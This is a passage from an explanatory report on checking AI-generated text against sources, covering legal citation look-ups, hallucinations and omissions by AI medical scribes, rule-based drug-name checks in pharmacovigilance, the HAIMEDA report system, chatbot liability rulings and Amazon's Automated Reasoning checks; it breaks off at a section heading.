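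None of the five steps catches a case that is real, accurately quoted and on point, but no longer good law because a later court overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated each case. Commercial citators come with paid subscriptions, but Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

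### Research products with retrieval

Legal research products try to prevent these errors earlier, by retrieving text from collections of real decisions. This should sharply reduce invented cases, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, found that leading AI legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. Errors from such products have also reached the courts. Social Science Space lists Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI among the tools named in incidents up to mid-December 2025, along with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude.

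The 17% to 33% range describes products from 2025 or earlier. The models inside such products have improved since then, so the rates today are probably lower. They are unlikely to be close to zero, given that about a third of the claims made by two strong general models with web search failed on HalluHard's legal questions in early 2026. (That benchmark counts claims and did not test specialist legal products, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has changed.)

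The legal AI company Harvey built a newer test, which covers whole briefs, from decisions in CourtListener and federal court records. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener for case law. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator would catch the reliance on set-aside decisions, but the other two are errors of judgement that a database look-up would not reveal.

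Connecting a chatbot to a case database, as Free Law Project now allows, has a similar limit. The model can look up real cases instead of guessing at them, but it can still misdescribe them. Retrieval and look-up both work best against nonexistent cases, so a look-up run on the output of a product with good retrieval may find few errors. A user could easily mistake that result for proof that the output is sound.

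### What a check costs

Hicks explains what Citation Lookup and its developer interface do, but gives no figures for how many real citations they fail to find or how many false ones they approve. The first number determines how much work the check creates. Suppose a program fails to find 2% of real citations, perhaps because a decision is very recent or the lawyer mistyped a page number. If the failures are independent, a brief with 30 real citations has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

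A false alarm is tolerable when a lawyer can check it, usually by opening the decision. It would be less tolerable if a court rejected filings automatically, and people without a lawyer would suffer most because they may not know how to find an unpublished decision. A citation's absence from the database is also only weak evidence that it was invented, unless the database is complete for that court and period. Completeness also made the fixture list useful in Birmingham.

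Reading the cited sources takes the most time. If a careful reader needs ten minutes per citation to find and compare the relevant passage, a brief with 30 citations takes five hours. A model judge could do a first pass, although the human check of HalluHard's judge included no legal claims. Software that detects AI-written text can't replace this reading because, as Brinsa points out, it can cast doubt on who wrote a passage but can't establish what the law is.

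### What courts require

Most American courts already had a rule that covers invented cases. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law. In *Leiske*, the judge held that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

Some judges now require people to disclose their use of generative AI in filings. After the *Deutsch* and *Terramar* errors, the same Delaware judge ordered the man who had filed them to attach a sworn statement to any later filing prepared with generative AI, according to Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings*. A judge in the state's Superior Court told both sides in another case to certify any use of generative AI, according to Ropes & Gray. In New Mexico, judges are preparing separate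 guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people representing themselves, and told state legislators in August that the invented witnesses showed why the guidelines were needed, according to KANW (2026).

Florida's rule is more useful because it covers the citations rather than the tool. In late May 2026 the state's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify in each filing that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A look-up can establish that an authority exists, but checking that it is accurately cited takes more work, and a signature does not show whether anyone did that work. The order in *Leiske* required Rollo to describe, after the fact, the instructions given to the paralegal, the tools used for the check, and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. Courts could ask for the same record at filing, with the passage that supports each claim marked,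 so that an opponent or a clerk could check a citation without reading the whole decision.

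## Medical documents checked against their sources

Checking the appeal brief against the transcript of Oscar Sandoval's trial would have exposed the four invented witnesses. Many medical documents also have a source to check against. A clinic note summarizes a conversation, a translated side-effect report has an original, and a damage assessment for a broken ventilator draws on details that an engineer entered. A program can compare each document with its source without a database of everything that is true.

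AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, create much of the need for such checks. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a body that speaks for patients, found scribes had got drugs and diagnoses wrong. Twenty-seven scribes are in use, and none falls under medical-device regulation. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

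### Invented speech

A scribe that works from a transcript can carry the transcript's errors into the note. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from research interviews in which people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Later accounts sometimes wrongly describe them as medical conversations.

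To find invented text, the researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice and looked for passages that changed between runs and made the transcript longer than the human one. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper's first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its second added an egg wash. The researchers confirmed by hand that 187 recordings (1.4%) had invented text in at least one run. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses any text Whisper invented identically both times, a weakness it shares with semantic entropy.

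Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful. Some described violence, some included invented names, relationships or illnesses, and some thanked viewers for watching. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, since an average of 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others.

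By December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings. The comparison favors the other services, because Koenecke and colleagues had chosen these recordings because Whisper had failed on them.

Whisper still produces text that no one spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites Barański and colleagues' finding that the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of clips with no speech in them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for the same version on their own test set and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*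 (2026) points out that the fault can also spread, because developers train other models on Whisper's transcripts.

These high rates apply only to clips without speech, so they don't predict how often Whisper errs in a conversation. A simple rule can catch this kind of error. The correct transcript of silence is empty, so a program could delete any text attached to a stretch where a separate speech detector finds no speech. This would occasionally delete real words, when the detector missed a faint voice.

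### Errors in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues checked model-written consultation notes sentence by sentence. They worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. They tested 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts for a 2023 version of GPT-4, on 25 consultation transcripts each. Nearly all the transcripts came from mock primary care appointments. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

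Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of all sentences in the consultation, including greetings and asides, so the share of *relevant* sentences left out must be higher.

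The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The set-up that did best on omissions produced no major omissions and 2 major hallucinations in 25 notes. In another set-up, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note and produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for an ordinary structured prompt. The team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used for scoring, so the best results probably overstate performance somewhat.

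The share of whole notes affected is much higher than the rate per sentence, as with HalluHard's rate per claim. If errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination, given an average of 29 sentences per note. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a figure not far from that, 42%, for GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The low end matches the per-sentence figure of Asgari and colleagues, so part of the range may come from studies counting different units.

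| Documents | Counted per | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 notes, mostly from mock consultations | Sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Document | 42% | 47% |
| Scribe notes from working clinics | Document | 11.5% | 18% |

The last row comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Besides the hallucinations and omissions, 9.3% of the drafts contained real information from the visit that didn't belong in the note or that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person. One draft listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

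Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm. One told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

The 11.5% may be lower than the GPT-4 figures because the product was better or because the physicians missed more errors. They rated their own visits, typically about four hours later, and did not systematically compare the drafts with a recording, so they would notice a false diagnosis of diabetes more readily than a wrong detail about when a cough began.

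Clinics rely on the physician to correct the draft before signing it. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. Some of these may have needed no correction, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported errors. *From authoring to editing*, a proposed training framework for junior doctors, points out that published studies don't show whether clinicians catch the errors when they review such notes, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they do.

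### A hard stop for drug names

Some drug errors are easy to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic describes an AI scribe that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Other errors look normal. In the tests in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. All three are real drugs, so a program that checked only whether each name existed, without comparing the names with the source, would miss the error.

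In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) built such a comparison for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects once a drug or vaccine is in use. The manufacturer GSK receives reports of suspected side effects from many countries. The team trained a language model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives, then had drug-safety experts review 210 of the narratives.

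The experts found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127 narratives (60%, though the paper's text gives 59%) and judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate. The model was old and small enough to run on local servers, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models translate today. But the model made many errors of its own, which test the checks more fairly than planted errors would.

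The drug-name rule, called MISMATCH, works as follows:

1. Search the Japanese source for every name in the company's drug dictionary.
2. Search the English narrative in the same way.
3. Treat a drug's generic name and its trade names as the same drug.
4. List every drug that appears in only one of the two texts. If there are any, take the report out of normal processing and send it for correction.

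Writing *S* for the set of drugs found in the source and *T* for those found in the translation, the rule stops the report when

$$(S \setminus T)\,\cup\,(T \setminus S) \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose the source names amoxicillin and ibuprofen, and the translation names amoxicillin and naproxen. Ibuprofen is missing and naproxen is new, and either discrepancy alone is enough to stop the report.

Hakim and colleagues class an invented drug name as a "never event", a hospital term for a serious incident that proper precautions should always prevent. Safety staff look for patterns across many reports, and the drug name determines which product a reaction counts against. A wrong name adds a false case to the record of a drug that didn't cause the reaction and removes a real case from that of the drug that may have. Someone who reads only the English cannot notice the error. A warning that left the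 name in place would also be risky, because a reviewer might later remember the false name as true even after correcting it.

A hard stop also needs a test that gives a clear result and whose false alarms are quick to handle. Two lists of drug names either match or don't, and a reviewer can resolve a needless stop by briefly checking the original.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a similar safeguard in MEDIC, a system that suggests directions for prescriptions. If the model extracts the verb "apply" for a tablet but the medication catalogue has "take", MEDIC makes no suggestion.

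In 20 randomly selected cases, MISMATCH flagged every drug name the experts had marked as invented. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each case had contained one invented name, catching all 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. Hakim and colleagues hope such rules will let companies promise that certain errors cannot occur, but 20 cases are too few to support that promise.

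The rule can also miss a drug name that the model misspells. The misspelling isn't in the dictionary, so the search of the English text doesn't find it. If the correct spelling appears nowhere else, the drug in the source has no match and the rule still stops the report. But if the narrative spells the name correctly once and wrongly later, the correct mention satisfies the rule and the misspelling goes undetected. A made-up name could go undetected in the same way, provided all the real names were present. The rule doesn't test the dose, or whether the patient took the drug before or after the reaction.

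Hakim and colleagues applied the same matching to side effects, using a standard medical dictionary with about 28,000 preferred terms. Even the existing human translations often had many unmatched terms, probably because people describe side effects in ordinary words, such as "felt sick" where the dictionary has "nausea". Blocking every report with such a mismatch would hold up many good ones, so the rule suits drug names much better than side effects.

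### Softer warnings

Two further checks produce scores instead of stopping the process. The first looks for documents that aren't side-effect reports. It turns each incoming document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures the distance to the nearest reports in the training data. Hakim and colleagues mixed in 25 documents that did not belong, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. The check separated them from real reports with an AUROC of 0.80, which is good enough to flag documents for human review but not to discard them automatically.

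The second soft check measures the model's uncertainty about each token it writes and highlights the least certain passages for a reviewer. Contrary to what the check assumes, narratives that the experts judged clinically accurate tended to have higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was most confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong.

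They still regard the scores as a subtle but useful signal, which seems generous, because a reviewer who trusted the overall scores would spend the most time on the better translations. The highlights might still help within a single narrative, but the evidence for this is one worked example.

### HAIMEDA's check before writing

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that combines hard rules with soft scores. It helps an engineer in Germany write damage reports on medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The engineer is a sworn expert witness with a duty of confidentiality, so the system runs entirely on a local computer. It generates text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 899 past reports.

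Its first check takes place before the model writes anything. A model that has to describe a damaged device without enough details may fill the gaps with invented ones. HAIMEDA therefore tests whether the engineer has supplied enough for the chapter in question. For the description of the damage, the rule is

$$(\text{type} \land \text{serial} \land \text{category}) \;\lor\; (\text{category} \land \text{damage} \land \text{party})$$

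where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The engineer can identify the device fully by its type, serial number and category. Alternatively, the category, a description of the damage and the party involved will do.

The program evaluates the rule with a *tableau*, a method from formal logic that splits a formula into branches. Each "or" opens a new branch, and each "and" adds a condition to the branch it is in. If every condition in at least one branch is met, the model may start writing.

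| Details supplied | First branch | Second branch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, serial, category | Met | Not met | Write |
| Category, damage, party | Not met | Met | Write |
| Type, category, damage | No serial | No party | Stop |
| Type, serial, damage, party | No category | No category | Stop |

A report with three details can pass while another with four fails, because both branches require the category. Of the 32 possible combinations of the five details, 7 pass. A checklist that required all five would reject 6 of those 7, and the engineer would have to look for a serial number the report might not need.

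Other rules depend on the content. If the engineer's text contains a safety-critical term, the input must also give the type of failure and a regulatory risk category. Failing to meet some rules blocks the model, while failing to meet less important ones only produces a warning.

A condition such as "serial" checks only that the field has been filled in, so the number may still be wrong. The rules can remove one cause of hallucination, but they can't check what the model then writes or what the engineer typed.

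### Comparing values and comparing prose

After the model writes a chapter, HAIMEDA compares it with the input. It flags content the input doesn't support as a possible hallucination and input missing from the chapter as a possible omission. The engineer sees both and decides what to change.

The program uses pattern matching for dates, identifiers and numbers. A date pattern might match two digits, a full stop, two more digits, another full stop and four digits. The program stores each value in several formats, so that 2024-11-03 in the input matches 03.11.2024 in the chapter. It flags an identifier in which the letter O has replaced a zero, because the identifier does not match.

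Exact comparison suits these values because a program can list the few acceptable forms of each. A sentence can be worded in too many ways to list, so HAIMEDA gives each pair of statements five similarity scores. Some measure shared words, with extra weight for rare words or keywords, and others compare meaning through embeddings. A weighted combination of the five gives an overall score, and the agreement among them gives a confidence level. By default, a statement counts as supported if its overall score is above 45% and its confidence is above 40%.

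Similarity to the source is a poor measure of accuracy when one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a model drops "no" from "The pump showed no signs of liquid damage," the false sentence still contains seven of the eight original words, while the accurate paraphrase "Moisture had not got into the device" shares only "the". Comparing embeddings helps to recognize the paraphrase, but a sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings too. This is a serious weakness for medical text, since 56 of the 191 hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found were negations.

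Sigloch and Benzmüller also combine the results into a single coverage score, with a weight of 0.5 for each date or identifier and 0.2 for each statement. The formula, given in the paper's appendix, shows why an average can't replace a hard stop. In a chapter with two dates, two identifiers and 20 statements, one wrong identifier would leave the score at 92%, even if that identifier was the serial number of the damaged device.

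### What HAIMEDA caught and what it cost

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times on correct statements from real reports, text with planted errors, and text from which they had removed important information.

| What HAIMEDA checked | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers, numbers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
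| Phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 100% is expected, because a correctly programmed test for an empty field always finds one. The input rules took less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the statement check took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

The reasons exact comparison missed 17% of the invented values are less obvious. Some values probably had a form that no pattern covered, such as a corrupted identifier in the middle of a sentence. Comparing lists can also miss a real value in the wrong place. If the model gives the date of purchase as the date of the accident, the comparison doesn't flag the error because that date occurs in the input.

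All these detection rates were measured on planted errors, and the model's own errors are likely to be harder to catch. Sigloch and Benzmüller mention stock phrases that the model learned from past reports, which fit the chapter but not the case. Such a phrase resembles what a correct report would contain, so a similarity score is poorly suited to detecting it.

The correct statements in the test should have shown how often HAIMEDA raises false alarms, but neither the main paper nor its appendix gives that figure. The appendix lists the thresholds, which the researchers say they chose to balance the two kinds of error.

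The missing figure strongly affects how useful the check is in practice. Suppose a chapter has 40 statements, four of them wrong. At a detection rate of 72%, the check flags about three of the four. If it also flags 5% of the correct statements, the engineer has about five flags to review. If it flags 30% of them, the engineer has about 14, most of them on correct statements, and may start dismissing flags without reading them.

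This extra work may have shown up in the trial of the whole system. The engineer wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three of similar scope without it. Writing time fell by 50% and research time by 33%, but the final review took twice as long. The net saving was 30%. Because the trial involved only one person and six reports, differences between the cases could account for much of that. The review may have taken longer because of false alarms, or because checking text someone else has written takes more care. The trial can't separate the two, and it didn't test for automation bias.

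### Why omissions are harder to find in prose

HAIMEDA detected 90% of missing values and 83% of invented ones, but 65% of missing statements and 72% of invented ones. So omissions are not always harder to detect than inventions; it depends on whether the program has been given exactly what should be there.

The program can check an invented statement by searching the source for support. An omitted statement leaves no sentence in the output to check, so the program has to find the closest output sentence for each statement in the source and decide whether the match is so poor that the content must be missing. It can miss an omission when a loosely related sentence scores high enough to count as a match.

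A summary is also supposed to leave things out. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, transcripts averaged 110 sentences and notes averaged 29, so a program that flagged everything missing would be useless. Someone has to judge which missing sentences matter for each patient. For example, a remark about a holiday may be small talk or may help diagnose malaria.

One way to reduce omissions is to turn expected content into required fields. In a series of four set-ups, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a fixed structure for each of the patient's problems. They then added instructions to list every medicine with its dose and frequency, include important negative findings, and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 61 to none. A rule can then detect an empty allergy field as easily as HAIMEDA detects a missing serial number. The method covers only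 the content its designers specify, and a required field may lead the model to invent an entry, so the form needs to allow "not mentioned".

### Errors already in the source

A comparison with the source can't catch an error that the source contains. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with 20 planted interpreting errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, the scribes passed on 8 and 10 respectively. Of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's words, they passed on only 3 and 2, perhaps because they also had access to the original speech. Checking these notes against the interpreter's words would have missed most of the mistakes.

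The source can also contain statements that the speaker later retracted. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation from a study of three commercial scribes by Sebastian Fox and colleagues. The clinician suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint) but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe recorded the spica as applied. Pattern matching would find "thumb spica" in the transcript and accept the note. To catch the error, a verifier would have to determine which of the two the clinician chose.

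Sentences that Whisper invents are a simpler problem, as long as the audio still exists. Comparing the note with the transcript won't expose them, because the transcript contains them too, but anyone who plays the recording will hear that nobody said them. Clinics have good privacy reasons to delete recordings quickly. If they do so before the physician signs the note, the note can only be checked against the transcript, which still contains the invented sentences.

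## Company policies checked by a logic solver: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A doctor can correct an AI scribe's draft before signing it, but a customer-service chatbot usually replies directly to the customer. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for those replies. Company policies consist largely of rules about who qualifies for what, so a program can check whether an answer follows from them. Amazon sells a service that does this with an SMT solver.

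### Liability for a chatbot's answers

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated this policy.

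In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favor. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

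The tribunal made small arithmetic errors that reduced Moffatt's damages. Rivers added fares of C$794.98 and C$845.38 and got C$1,630.36, which is C$10 too low, and made another C$10 error in calculating the reduced fare. The damages should have been C$670.88.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong advice may have come from an older scripted program rather than a generative model.

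A German ruling of 12 May 2026 deals with a clearer case of hallucination. A chatbot used by Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, told a visitor that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had qualified as a specialist. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate text on its website. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that accurate training data made no difference because the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's statements as the company's own. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

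After the complaint, Aesthetify told the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removes the word from replies. The judges took how easy the fix was as evidence that the company could have prevented the error before launch. The filter is a very crude rule-based verifier. It also stops the chatbot from correctly giving the titles of the doctors Aesthetify had advertised who did hold specialist titles.

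Courts are less consistent about general-purpose AI tools. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users can check the summaries for themselves, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The judges thought the summaries would be much less useful if people had to verify every statement, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, and the ruling was not yet final.

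The Hangzhou Internet Court in China had reached the opposite result in January. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised a user named Liang 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that a machine's output could not be a binding offer, according to City News Service. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as fault-based, so a false answer alone does not make the provider liable. Liang was asking a general chatbot about someone else's campus, whereas Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots were describing their owners' business.

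DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision on the same point as of June. A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### From a policy document to logical rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, released Automated Reasoning checks to customers in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how well it performed. All but one of them work for AWS.

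The first stage turns a policy document into a *policy model*, a set of variables and logical rules. The customer does this once for each policy.

1. *Translate.* The program splits the document into short passages. A language model picks out the statements that logic can express, defines variables for the facts involved, and writes rules that connect them. If a rule is malformed, the model gets the error and tries again.
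2. *Combine.* The program merges the rules from all the passages. It compares the descriptions of the variables and treats closely similar ones as a single variable, so that two passages about length of service refer to the same number.
3. *Vet.* People who know the policy read the rules, either in logic notation or in English built from fixed templates. Automatic checks point out contradictory rules and unused variables. Staff can also write test questions with known answers, and the solver can generate further test cases.

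AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a rule on parental leave as an example:

$$(\text{fullTime} \land \text{months} > 12) \;\rightarrow\; \text{eligible}$$

The arrow means "if … then", so the rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for leave. With this rule alone, the solver can't conclude that someone with three months' service is *not* eligible, because the rule doesn't cover them. Most readers of a staff handbook would assume that other employees don't qualify, but the solver needs a second rule to exclude them, and vetting has to catch such gaps.

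Reviewing the generated rules can take a lot of work. From one 274-page document, the program produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. A person spending one minute on each rule would need more than 24 hours to read them all, and more time to consider how they interact.

### From an answer to a verdict

The second stage runs every time the chatbot answers. Language models translate the question and answer into premises, *P*, and a conclusion, *C*, using the variables in the policy model, *M*. If a user asks, "I'm full-time and have worked here for 18 months, so can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", the premises are fullTime and months = 18, and the conclusion is eligible.

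The solver then searches for a situation in which the rules and premises all hold but the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion must be true. The solver also searches for a situation in which the rules and premises hold and the conclusion is true. These two searches, together with a check that the premises are consistent with the rules, give four verdicts. ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". The examples assume the parental-leave rule and a rule that months of service can't be negative.

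| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | "I've worked here for −3 months." |
| Invalid | $M \land P \models \neg C$ | Full-time, 18 months: "You aren't eligible." |
| Valid | $M \land P \models C$ | Full-time, 18 months: "You're eligible." |
| Satisfiable | Neither *C* nor ¬*C* follows | 18 months, hours unknown: "You're eligible." |

The program tests for Impossible first because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Without that test, any answer to the employee with −3 months' service would count as Valid.

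The Air Canada chatbot's advice should have received the result Invalid. Its premise was that the customer had already travelled, and its conclusion was that the customer could still claim the reduced fare, but the policy excluded claims after travel.

The solver's proof covers only the formulas, which language models write. To reduce translation errors, the service has three models translate each answer separately. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still agree. The confidence score for a claim is the share of translations that entail it without making its premises contradictory. By default, all three must meet this condition, or the verdict is "translation ambiguous". The service returns other results for text that is too long or that the policy's variables can't express.

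Agreement among translations has the same weakness as agreement among sampled answers, because three models can mistranslate a sentence in the same way. Amazon also applies automated reasoning to AI agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*. Access permissions are normally already machine-readable, so checking them should require much less translation.

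### A park visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the check with the pricing rules of an invented park. Regular admission is $50, and in the low season it is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits, each worth $1 at the gate. Credits cost 60 cents each and come in blocks of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

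A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season. The chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Admission before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part paid with credits | None | −$15.00 |
| Price of the credits | None | +$9.00 |
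| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Tax | +$3.25 | +$3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits the visitor can enter and has 6 cents left. No other number of credits works, because 10 credits bring the total to $37.54 and 20 would cover more than half the admission.

The verdict is Satisfiable. The solver returns one situation in which the visitor has no credits and can't enter, and another in which the visitor has 15 credits and can. The chatbot's "no" therefore doesn't follow from the policy.

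An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, the same question, and both accepted "no" as the answer. Both calculated $35.75 correctly and identified that credits would reduce the discount, but they concluded without doing the calculation that credits could only make the visit more expensive. The solver avoids this mistake because it doesn't rule out an option without testing it. Current models may well avoid it too.

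A plain "yes" would also be Satisfiable, because the policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, even though the visitor can choose it. Only an answer that mentions the credits, such as "Yes, if you buy 15", can be Valid. This strictness is useful here because the visitor needs to know about the credits, but it also explains how the service can reject many answers that a person would accept.

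### What the main test found

The main test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues took 377 correct answers and added 186 answers that the service should not approve. Of the 186, 112 contradicted the document, 56 left out a necessary condition, 4 combined contradictory conditions, and 14 were for questions that the document didn't answer. They ran all 563 answers through the service three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service wrote the rules automatically, and nobody vetted them.

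Under the strictest setting, in which all three translations had to agree, the service approved 179 answers. Of these approvals, 169 were right and 10 were wrong. Amazon's headline measure is the soundness rate:

$$1 - \frac{\text{false approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

The same results look much less impressive by other measures. Of the answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%.

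A checker that rejected every answer would have a soundness rate of 100%, because it would never approve a wrong one. The rate also overstates how good a checker is when the chatbot is rarely wrong. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, a checker that approves every answer has a soundness rate of 99%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. It is reasonable for that purpose, but a person who has received an approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and the relevant figure is 5.6%.

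The 5.6% error rate among approved answers depends on the share of faulty answers in the test, which was a third. If a chatbot were wrong 10% of the time and the service approved correct and faulty answers at the same rates as in the test, about 1.3% of approved answers would be wrong, and the service would approve fewer than one answer in seven.

With only ten false approvals, the estimate is also too imprecise to establish that the soundness rate is above 99%. If the 1,689 decisions were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 98.9% and 99.7%. The uncertainty is greater because the same items were repeated three times.

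Like HAIMEDA's tests, this test relied mostly on planted errors. An and colleagues made them mechanically, by deleting a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They caution that language models' own mistakes may differ from these.

### The advertised 99%

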